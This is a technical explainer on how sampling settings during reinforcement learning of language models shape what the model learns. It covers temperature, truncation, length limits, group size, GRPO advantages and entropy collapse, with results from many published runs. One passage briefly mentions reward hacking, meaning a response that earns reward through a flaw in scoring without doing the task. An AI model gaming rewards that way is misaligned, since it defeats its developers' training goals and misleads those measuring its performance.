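# How rollout sampling settings during reinforcement learning change what a language model learns

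## How sampled responses become learned behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, some procedure gives the result a number (the reward), and an update makes well-scored actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with rewards from a model of human preferences. More recent work relies on rewards that a program can determine, e.g. by checking whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests.

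In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses (rollouts) and learns from the scores they get, rather than imitating text written in advance. Sampling settings control how much randomness is allowed in these responses, which tokens are ruled out, how long a response may run, and how many attempts the model makes at each prompt. These settings determine which behaviours get scored, though it is easy to leave them at the training software's defaults.

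### The training loop

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. Yang and colleagues describe this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the draws. The rollout ends when the model draws a special end token or reaches a maximum length. Typically, only then is a reward given, as a single number for the whole response.

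One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. For each prompt, sample G rollouts. G is the group size.
3. Score every rollout.
4. Turn the scores into advantages. A rollout's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, usually the average of its group.
5. Update the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. Then go back to step 1 with the new weights.

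Each step of the runs in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, for a total of 1,024 responses. One run started from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters and no prior training on example answers. Over that run, the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%, while the median length grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. Nobody had shown the model a long, properly finished solution, but it produced some by chance. These scored better than the responses sampled alongside them, so the updates made similar solutions more likely.

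Most large systems split the loop across two sets of processors. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which one set generates rollouts with software built for speed and the other computes the updates. The sampler is the probability distribution the rollouts are drawn from, after all sampling settings have been applied. The learner is the copy of the model whose probabilities and gradients are used in the update. Ideally the sampler's probabilities match the learner's, but in practice they often diverge.

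### The group-relative rule

The commonest way to do steps 4 and 5 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If the G rollouts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

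Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G)

If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65 and each wrong one's would be about −0.38, so a correct rollout is reinforced more strongly when fewer rollouts in its group are correct.

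Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a page of aimless reasoning before the answer, training reinforces that reasoning along with the answer. Only comparison with many other rollouts can distinguish the two.

The advantage then enters an objective which the update tries to increase. Each token contributes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the importance ratio: the learner's probability of the token divided by the sampler's. If the two agree, ρ is 1 and the clipping does nothing. The ratio matters when the learner has moved on since the rollout, for instance because the trainer makes several updates on one batch. Say the sampler drew a token with probability 0.20 and the learner now gives it 0.30. The ratio is 1.5. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective counts it as 1.2 and the token stops adding to the gradient,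 which keeps one batch of rollouts from pushing the model too far.

Teams vary the recipe. Khatri and colleagues leave out the penalty *DeepSeekMath* uses to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference copy. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, do not divide by the standard deviation, so the group of eight above would get advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. This choice seems to matter little. Khatri and colleagues tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, and not at all, and the three performed about equally well. The original rule averages over the tokens of each rollout, then over rollouts. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, instead averages over all the tokens in the batch at once, which gives long responses more weight.

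In most of these variations, if all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In the runs behind *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026), most groups of eight were uniformly right or uniformly wrong. Senghaas and colleagues stop sampling a prompt once the model always solves it, and Microsoft AI trains only on problems where between 10% and 80% of the rollouts earn a reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners also often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods because each rollout is judged against the others in its group.

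### Settings as filters in front of the reward

In a simple example, a model chooses among three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) gives the effect of a plain gradient step of size η. The drawn token's logit rises by ηA(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability, and every other token's logit falls by ηA times its own probability. If the model draws the third token and the rollout is correct, with the advantage of +1.73 from the group of eight, the third token's logit rises by 1.58η, while the first falls by 1.15η and the second by 0.42η.

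Now suppose the same draw ends in a wrong answer, with an advantage of −0.58. The third token loses 0.53η, the first gains 0.38η and the second gains 0.14η. Penalising an unlikely token therefore mostly raises the token that was already most likely. The update does not single out an untried alternative, however good it might have been.

This arithmetic treats the position as if it had its own logits. A real network uses the same weights for every position and prompt, so an update can indirectly make a behaviour more or less likely even if it was never sampled. But the update acts directly only on what the model sampled, so if a sampling setting keeps a behaviour out of the rollouts, the reward cannot directly reinforce or discourage it. This is true of both a clever proof and a reward hack, which is a response that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

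**Temperature** (T) is the number by which the sampler divides the logits before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

An equivalent form, in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales. As T approaches 0 the sampler always picks the top token, and as T grows without bound every token becomes equally likely. For the three tokens above:

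| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The top token remains the most likely, but the third most likely token is almost five times as probable at a temperature of 1.4 as at 0.6. These differences multiply over a long response. A line of reasoning that needs the third token at two points would appear about once in 52 attempts at T = 1.4, once in 123 at T = 1, and once in nearly 1,200 at T = 0.6. Mistakes that depend on unlikely tokens also become more frequent at higher temperatures in the same way.

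**Truncated sampling** removes the less probable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. In the example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 removes the third token, and so does top-p with p = 0.9, because the first two tokens hold 0.91 of the probability. At T = 1.4 they hold only 0.86, so the same top-p keeps the third token. Because the settings interact, knowing only one of them reveals little about the sampler.

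A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, but sampling more rollouts can make up for this. Truncation sets the probability of the tokens it excludes to exactly zero, so they never appear at that position, however many rollouts are sampled. Exact sampling means temperature 1 and no truncation, so in principle the sampler and the learner have the same distribution.

During training, Microsoft AI's model began to mix foreign words into its English reasoning. The team added a reward term to discourage this, and found that top-p sampling worked about as well at stopping single stray words. The reward term teaches the model to avoid the words, whereas top-p only prevents the sampler from drawing them, so they may come back if someone later runs the model without top-p.

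**The length limit** is the largest number of tokens a rollout may contain. A method that needs 5,000 tokens cannot earn a reward under a limit of 4,000. A rollout that reaches the limit (an over-length response) usually stops before giving a final answer. The trainer can mask it, which leaves it out of the loss, or fail it, which gives it zero reward and trains on it like any other wrong answer. In Wang and colleagues' runs of a two-billion-parameter model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, about 30% of responses reached the limit. A limit that suits the start of a run can also be too low later. By the end of Qwen3-4B's run, more than half of its responses were longer than 2,048 tokens.

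Increasing the **group size** makes rare behaviours more likely to appear. A behaviour with a 1% chance per rollout appears at least once in 8% of groups of eight and in 72% of groups of 128.

### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, averaged over positions. An entropy of H nats (the unit based on natural logarithms) corresponds to an even choice among e^H tokens, so 0 means the model is certain and 0.69 means an even choice between two tokens. Practitioners track entropy during training as a rough gauge of how much the model still explores.

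Some decline in entropy is normal. An, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *POLARIS* that training raises the probability of whatever earned reward, so the model's rollouts come to resemble one another. Entropy collapse happens when this goes too far too early and the model settles on a narrow set of answers. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report, that collapse is especially damaging for GRPO, which needs differences within a group. If eight rollouts are nearly identical, they tend to earn the same reward, so the advantages vanish and training does little to move the model toward different answers.

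Entropy explosion is the opposite failure, in which the model spreads its probability over more and more tokens until its output is close to nonsense. It is easier to notice than collapse and does damage much faster. In one set of runs by Wang and colleagues with truncated sampling, entropy started at 0.30 nats, passed 0.5 at step 17 and reached between 4.4 and 5.5 at step 50, equivalent to an even choice among 85 to 250 tokens at every position. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to 28% at step 25 and to zero at step 50. A second set of runs differed only in masking over-length responses instead of marking them as failures. Entropy in those runs fell to 0.07 nats by step 100, but the models still solved 61% to 69% of the held-out problems.

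Low entropy does not by itself prove that a run is ruined, and 100 steps are too few to show how lost variety harms the model later. Practitioners want entropy that is neither too high nor too low. Microsoft AI keeps its model's entropy near a target of 0.3 nats by adjusting the upper clipping bound after every step. Entropy exploded when the bound was set too high and collapsed when it was set too low.

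### What public reports disclose

The table gives the settings of several published runs. The length limits are not strictly comparable because some include the prompt. For example, the 16,384-token limit used by Khatri and colleagues includes 2,048 tokens for the prompt.

| Source and model | Rollouts per prompt | Length limit (tokens) | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath*, 7B | 64 | 1,024 | One update per batch of rollouts |
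| Liu and colleagues (NVIDIA), 1.5B | 16, later 32, then 16 again | About 8K, then 16K in the last stage | T = 1.2 |
| An and colleagues (Polaris), 4B | 8 | Up to 52K | T = 1.4, then 1.45, then 1.5 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B | 16 | 16,384 | 48 prompts per update |
| Senghaas and colleagues (INTELLECT-3), 106B | 16 | 65,536 | 256 prompts per batch |
| Microsoft AI (MAI-Thinking-1) | 128 | 8K, doubled in stages to 128K | Top-p 0.97 |
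| Wang and colleagues, 2B test runs | 8 | 2,048 | Several samplers compared, including exact sampling |

Group sizes differ by a factor of 16 and length limits by a factor of more than 100. The runs also differ in model, data and algorithm, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. Even a single team may need different values for different models. An and colleagues started training their 4B model at a temperature of 1.4 and their 7B model, which came from a different parent model, at 0.7.

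Runs with published sampling settings are not a representative sample of training runs. Wang and colleagues surveyed technical reports and public recipes, and based their estimate of common practice on 105 of them. Fifty of these, including most of the reports on large models, did not disclose how responses were sampled during training. Of the other 55, 46 used no truncation and a temperature that the learner also applied. Most training frameworks likewise default to temperature 1 with truncation off. However, ROLL, one of the frameworks in the survey, defaults to a temperature of 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, so a team that keeps those defaults trains with heavy truncation.

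The sampling settings recommended with a released model, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are not a reliable substitute for missing information about its training settings. Wang and colleagues treated those figures as evaluation settings and did not count them as evidence about training. Training and evaluation settings can differ widely. For example, Liu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.2 and tested the finished model at 0.6.

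## Choosing a sampling temperature

A sampling temperature that is too low or too high wastes rollouts. If it is too low, the responses in a group are nearly alike, so the model learns little from comparing them. If it is too high, the responses differ but contain more unlikely tokens, each of which may introduce a reasoning error. The model learns just as little from a group in which every response fails.

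The cost is easy to work out when rewards are simply right or wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability q per rollout, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

If each rollout has probability q = 0.3 of being correct, a group of eight has a 94% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both correct and incorrect rollouts. If a higher temperature disrupts the reasoning enough to cut q to 0.02, that chance drops to 15%. A lower temperature can reduce it just as much, because it makes the model favor its most probable approach to the prompt. If that approach is right, q may rise to 0.98, which again leaves only 15% of groups mixed, and if it is wrong, q falls toward zero, leaving few mixed groups.

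*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu et al., 2025) suggests that when the responses in a mixed group are very similar, the update concentrates on a narrow set of tokens, which then take up most of the probability. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu et al., 2025) derives the expected change in a token's logit. When the advantages average to zero, this change is ηpA, where η is the step size, p the token's probability and A its advantage. The logit of a token sampled once in a thousand tries therefore barely changes on average, even if the token's advantage is large, and lowering the temperature makes more tokens this rare.

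### Comparisons of fixed temperatures

He et al. at Skywork AI compared sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 by training an early version of their 32B model on only maths problems. Both runs used 64 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and a length limit of 16K tokens. The team tested both models at temperature 0.6 on AIME 2025, a competition exam with 30 problems, and averaged eight attempts at each problem. The run at 1.0 scored lower in the early steps but ended with the larger improvement, while the run at 0.6 improved more slowly as training continued and then stagnated.

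According to He and colleagues, entropy at a temperature of 0.6 either started very low, as it did on maths data, or fell close to zero within about 100 steps. But both runs in the comparison had an adjustable entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below 0.2, and their entropy stayed around that level. The comparison therefore probably understates the harm of training at 0.6 without the bonus.

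*Scaling Up RL* compared sampling temperatures in the first and seventh of eight successive training runs. The first run started with a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Training at 0.6 became unstable, and average reward and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell markedly. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. In the seventh run, when the model was already strong, the higher temperature again gave better rewards and more stable validation scores.

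A high temperature delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it. Entropy started higher but still declined throughout training. The NVIDIA team also needed a wider upper clipping bound and a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

Both teams compared widely spaced temperatures. Their results show that 0.6 was too low for these models, but give little indication of how high is too high. Another NVIDIA group, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), included a value in between in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7B model, which had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, on maths problems at each of three temperatures. They tested every resulting model at 0.6, with 64 attempts per problem on AIME and eight on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

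| Training temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The lowest temperature scored worst on all four tests, though by only 0.1 points on one. The evidence for choosing 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker. The gap on AIME 2024 is 2.3 points, which is large next to the standard deviation of 0.7 reported for such a score, but the two are practically tied on AIME 2025. That standard deviation also reflects only random variation in testing, and a second training run at the same temperature might score differently.

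Early in the AceReason runs, rewards were 3–4% lower at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.85. Liu and colleagues conjecture that these poor early results pushed the model back toward its safest responses, which would explain why the run at 1.0 began with the most exploration but ended with less than the run at 0.85. Entropy rose in the run at 0.85, whereas it declined steadily in *Scaling Up RL*. One difference is that AceReason made a single update per batch of rollouts and *Scaling Up RL* made four, and He and colleagues found that reusing rollouts speeds up entropy collapse.

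The widest gap in temperature produced one of the smallest differences in accuracy. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.2 on two Qwen3 models, with four rollouts per prompt. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, accuracy was 67.0% at the higher temperature and 66.5% at the lower one for the 14B model, and 66.2% and 65.1% for the 32B model. The lower temperature gave better results for both models on one of the six benchmarks, a set of olympiad problems.

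The 14B model's training curves showed larger gaps, 60.0% against 54.8% on AIME 2024 and 44.2% against 37.5% on AIME 2025, but both gaps were under one point in the final evaluation. Lin and colleagues' late-training statistics cover steps 121 to 150, so the runs may also have been too short to show the stagnation that He and colleagues saw.

A small result from on-policy distillation, a related method, agrees with the others. In this method, a student model generates responses and a teacher model's token probabilities guide the update. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that lowering both models' temperatures from 1.0 to 0.8 hurt a 1.7B student's performance. Because both temperatures changed, the result can't be attributed to the student's sampling alone.

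### Choosing by accuracy and diversity

The Polaris team, An and colleagues, choose the temperature by measuring the starting model before any training. They sample responses at a range of temperatures and plot two quantities. One is average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. The other is diversity, measured as the number of distinct four-word sequences in the responses divided by the total number of such sequences. Diversity rises with temperature. Accuracy rises at first, levels off and then falls, which gives three zones:

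- In the robust generation zone, accuracy is high and flat. The temperature that developers recommend for using a model normally lies here.
- In the controlled exploration zone, accuracy is slightly lower but the responses are more diverse.
- In the performance collapse zone, the output fills with noise and accuracy drops sharply.

For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the first zone ran from 0.6 to 1.4, the second (the controlled exploration zone) from 1.4 to 1.55, and the third began at 1.55. An and colleagues recommend starting training at the temperature where accuracy begins to fall, which was 1.4 for this model. The same procedure gave 0.7 for the 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. In their comparison, a temperature from the controlled exploration zone gave the best training results, while performance declined in runs that started at the usual 0.6 or 1.0.

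AceReason allows a rough check because it also tested its starting model at several temperatures. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 62.0% at both 0.6 and 0.85 and 61.2% at 1.0, so the decline begins somewhere above 0.85, close to the temperature that worked best in training. But on AIME 2025, accuracy had already fallen from 48.4% to 46.3% at 0.85. The temperature at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the problems used to measure it, so it makes sense to use problems like those in the training set.

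Training can also succeed at temperatures outside the recommended zone. He and colleagues trained the same 7B distilled model at 1.0, well above Polaris's 0.7, in two projects. The earlier project used entropy control, and the later one used one update per batch. The later model's average score on two AIME exams and LiveCodeBench rose from 43.6% to 57.5%, though this doesn't show that 1.0 was better than 0.7 would have been.

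The upper boundary is also less firm than the Polaris plot suggests. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models trained stably on coding problems even at 1.8, a temperature in Polaris's collapse zone. Its experiments used different Qwen3 variants from Polaris's and limited responses to 4K tokens. Response length may explain part of the difference. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing a solution, 67% of 4,000-token solutions would stay on track, but only 20% of 16,000-token solutions would. A temperature that works for short programs could therefore be too high for long proofs.

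Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest a lower bound. They used a similar measure of diversity, computed over eight responses per problem, and found that it settled at about the same level regardless of temperature. Runs that began below that level kept losing diversity until training failed, which could happen at a temperature of 0.6. The bound is hard to use for a new model because it takes at least one completed run to find out where diversity will settle.

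Counting distinct word sequences is a crude way to measure exploration. Two responses can count as diverse when they only word the same method differently, and meaningless text scores very well. The accuracy curve therefore has to accompany the diversity curve.

### Choosing by entropy

The AceReason team's rule of thumb is to set the temperature so that the temperature-adjusted entropy stays around 0.3. This is the entropy of the distribution the sampler draws from, computed after dividing the logits by T. A model's entropy changes with temperature, so a team that samples at T = 0.6 but logs entropy at T = 1 would be comparing the wrong number with the target.

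An entropy of 0.3 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 1.35 tokens. The average is this low because most tokens in a solution are nearly certain, such as the second half of a word or the next symbol in an equation. Only a minority of positions involve a real choice.

The rule takes less work to apply than the Polaris procedure because it needs a batch of rollouts at each candidate temperature but no graded answers. It fits the AceReason runs reasonably well, as the best run started at an entropy of 0.26 and the other two at about 0.15 and 0.4. But entropy in the run at temperature 1.0 fell from 0.4 to 0.22, passing through 0.3, so the three runs support a starting entropy near 0.3 more clearly than they support any particular average over the whole run.

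Evidence from other teams is mixed. Microsoft AI also aims for an entropy of 0.3 nats, but reaches it by adjusting the clipping bound, so its choice is weak evidence about temperature. Test scores improved steadily when He and colleagues set an entropy floor of 0.2, which suggests that the target need not be exact. In Wang and colleagues' runs with truncated sampling, entropy started at the target but then exploded. Because a good starting entropy doesn't make up for other settings being wrong, entropy needs to be monitored throughout training.

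For a new model, the two rules work best together. The entropy rule quickly narrows the range of candidate temperatures, and a sweep with graded answers then shows whether accuracy holds up in that range. On the AceReason model, both give roughly the same temperature. If they disagree, the accuracy curve is the safer guide to the upper limit, because entropy alone doesn't distinguish useful alternatives from noise. The learner has to apply the same temperature as the sampler (see the section on consistency between the two).

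### Why the best value depends on the starting model

Temperature only rescales the logits, so its effect depends on how far apart they already are. A model with logits of 4, 2 and 0 gives the same probabilities at T = 2 as a model with logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives at T = 1. If one model's logits were uniformly twice as spread out as another's, Polaris's two starting temperatures would produce equal randomness, with 1.4 for the first model and 0.7 for the second. Real models don't differ by a uniform factor, but An and colleagues found that Qwen3 models produced less varied responses than the R1-distilled models at the same temperature.

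Earlier training is one source of these differences. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with the finished versions released after further training. The 31B model from Google's Gemma 4 family made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The pretrained version, which had a more lenient interface to make up for its lack of practice with tools, solved 87.6% of the tasks on some attempts but not all. The finished version solved 30.0% of the tasks on some attempts but not all, 26.0% every time and 44.0% never.

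Continuing reinforcement learning from the finished version with the same sampling settings would produce uniform groups on most of these tasks, even if the groups were large. A higher temperature might restore variation on some of them. The pretrained version's outputs already vary a great deal, so raising its temperature could mostly add errors.

Prompt difficulty matters too. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) tests a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 64 responses per problem. Before reinforcement learning, higher temperatures lowered accuracy on easy problems and slightly raised it on hard ones. A training set of hard problems may therefore justify a higher temperature than a set of easy ones for the same model.

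After GRPO, that model's accuracy hardly depended on temperature any more. An and colleagues saw a related change in their models, whose zones had moved toward higher temperatures after 800 steps. Both results suggest that a temperature chosen for the starting model may be too low later in the run, which is the main argument for changing it on a schedule. Meta's Llama 2 report (2023) had already described the best sampling temperature shifting as training on human feedback progressed.

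### Diversity, pass@k and response length

Most of the comparisons above use pass@1, the average accuracy of a single response, to judge a temperature. A model's owner may care as much about pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k responses solves. Pass@k matters whenever someone can check the answers and keep the good ones, as with code that has tests.

Changing the training temperature can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduces an algorithm called ROVER and varies its training temperature, which is 1 by default, on a 4B model over 300 steps. At 0.01, the model became almost deterministic, with better pass@1 and worse pass@k. At 4, entropy stayed constant instead of falling, and the model performed worse. ROVER works differently from GRPO, so the direction of the effect is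 more likely than its size to carry over to GRPO.

A model trained at T = 1 can also end up solving a narrower range of problems. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at that temperature, using eight rollouts per prompt, and then sampled 256 responses to each test problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, pass@1 rose from 40.7% to 53.3% while pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 72.6%. The trained model was more reliable on a single try, but it failed all 256 tries on some problems that the original model could solve.

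On AIME 2024, however, the same model's pass@256 rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, while that of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. The AceReason team found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k over its starting model even at large k. These studies differ in model, data and algorithm, and they don't isolate the effect of temperature. But they show that a rising pass@1 during training is no evidence that the model still produces a variety of solutions. Someone who needs that variety has to measure pass@k at a k close to the number of responses they will sample.

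Temperature can also change response length. In the late phase of Lin and colleagues' 14B runs, responses were longer at the lower temperature, averaging 3,915 tokens at 0.3 and 3,482 at 1.2. The limit of 8,192 tokens was reached by 16.0% of responses at 0.3 and 12.4% at 1.2. Part of any difference in reward between two temperatures may therefore come from how many rollouts finish within the limit, rather than from the quality of the reasoning.

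## Changing the temperature during a run or within a response

Training sharpens a model's distribution, so a temperature that suits the first training step may be too low for the last. Uncertainty also varies within a response. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of an 8B Llama model on general-knowledge questions and found that it fell, on average, as the response went on. They then made an R1-distilled model branch into several continuations at different points and took a majority vote among the branches. Early branching gave more accurate votes than late branching, probably because the first tokens often determine the approach and later ones carry it out.

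The paper also argues from information theory that entropy tends to fall with position, but this doesn't hold for text in general. For example, when a response opens with a stock phrase and then picks a method, entropy is higher at the choice of method than at the opening.

### Raising the temperature as entropy falls

The Polaris team (An and colleagues) raises the temperature between training stages. After each stage, they sample responses at several temperatures and pick the one that brings diversity back to its previous level. They suggest an increase of 0.05 if entropy has dropped slightly and more if it has dropped a lot. Their 7B model went from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1. Training went better than in a run at a constant temperature, and responses grew longer. However, this doesn't show that raising the temperature during training helped, since a higher constant temperature might have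 worked just as well.

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, automate the adjustment. After every step, they compare the current entropy H with the entropy of the first batch, H₀, and set

T_new = T × (1 + T × ln(H₀/H) / (ln V + ln ln V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, the denominator is 14.4. If entropy has slipped from 0.30 to 0.27, a temperature of 1 becomes 1.007, and if entropy has halved, it becomes 1.048. These small increases continue for as long as entropy stays below its starting level. In a variant, the target itself declines to 90% of H₀ over the last 40% of the run. Lower final targets, of 80% and 85%, made training unstable.

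The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks for a 1.5B distilled model, with three training runs per row.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant temperature of 1 | 51.2 | 79.8 |
| Constant temperature plus an entropy bonus | 49.7 | 78.4 |
| Entropy held steady | 51.4 | 81.8 |
| Entropy held steady, then lowered | 51.9 | 80.7 |

Holding entropy steady barely changed pass@1 but raised pass@16 by two points. On a 7B model, the declining-target variant gained only 0.65 and 0.42 points over the constant temperature. Liao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the entropy bonus did poorly. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the bonus remains in the update, and it pushes the model toward randomness. Changing the temperature doesn't add such a term to the update.

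In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a smooth linear rise, while raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps hurt accuracy. They conclude that the model needs time to settle between increases. But a linear rise gives it no such time, so the poor result for the smaller increases may be chance rather than an effect of their size.

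An automatic temperature controller can also make training worse. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) describes one that tracks the share of groups with mixed rewards, while the copy of the model that generates rollouts lags behind the learner. When that copy was refreshed every 96 steps, the controller and a linear rise from 0.8 to 1.0 both finished within 0.01 of the result from a constant low temperature. When it was refreshed every 192 steps, the controller raised the temperature to 1.05 and the run collapsed around step 290.

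### Cooling each response token by token

Exploratory Annealed Decoding, the method in *Let It Calm*, starts each response at a high temperature and lowers it as the response grows. The temperature for token t is

T(t) = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

At t = 0 the exponential equals 1, so the response starts at T_max, which is 1.2 by default. As the exponential grows, the temperature falls until it reaches the floor, T_min. The parameter d controls how fast it falls. It starts at 25 and increases by 5 with each training step, up to 40,000. Responses tend to lengthen during training, so a fixed d would leave too many of their tokens at the floor, where the text becomes repetitive.

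With a floor of 0.1, the setting for the smaller models, the schedule gives these temperatures:

| Training step | d | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 500 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 525 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 2,525 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The table doesn't show that the method keeps the temperature at 1 for a short opening stretch, where models often restate the question. At step 0, the formula's temperature falls below 1 after four tokens and reaches the floor by the nineteenth, so the model picks its top token almost everywhere. By step 500, the first 460 tokens have a temperature above 1. The temperature therefore changes over the run as well as within each response, and a comparison with a constant temperature can't separate the two effects.

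Yang and colleagues compared annealing with constant temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 by training a 1B Llama model and Qwen maths models of 1.5B and 7B. The annealed runs reached higher pass@16, but their lead shrank over time and was smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt. The 7B model needed a minimum temperature of 0.8, since lower temperatures could lead it to plausible but wrong solutions. Some runs became unstable unless the learner corrected for the changed temperature (see the section on consistency between sampler and learner). The schedule also improved majority voting when applied to Qwen2.5 models without further training, so part of its benefit comes from better samples.

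Position is only a rough guide to uncertainty, so the method of Zhuang and colleagues uses the entropy of each token instead. It applies the higher of two temperatures whenever the current entropy is in the top part of a list of recent entropies. With this method, a 1.5B maths model averaged 26.7% accuracy over four benchmarks, against 23.1% at a constant temperature of 1.0 and 24.6% at 1.2.

But pass@256 on AIME 2025 was only 40.5%, compared with 51.7% and 53.3% for the two constant temperatures and 44.4% for the untrained model. This looks more like a loss of variety. Zhuang and colleagues attribute it to stronger exploration, but a model that explores more should solve more problems in 256 attempts. When they added the method to a different training recipe on a distilled 1.5B model, test performance dropped sharply after step 100, although the training reward looked normal.

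### Sampling one prompt at several temperatures

A team that doesn't know the right temperature can sample each group of rollouts at several temperatures. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, which trained well only at constant temperatures below about 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 matched the fastest constant temperature early on and overtook it at step 95.

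In another test, training still worked when the mixture combined one sensible temperature, 1.0, with four that were clearly too high. When those four ranged from 1.8 to 2.1, the mixture matched the best constant temperature. When they ranged from 2.8 to 3.1, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the best constant temperature.

The group-relative rule suggests why. Suppose a group has five rollouts, one per temperature, and only the one at 1.0 succeeds. Its advantage is +2, and each failure's is −0.5. The update reinforces the successful rollout and penalises the unlikely tokens in the others, which mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. The drawback is that four-fifths of the rollouts have almost no chance of success.

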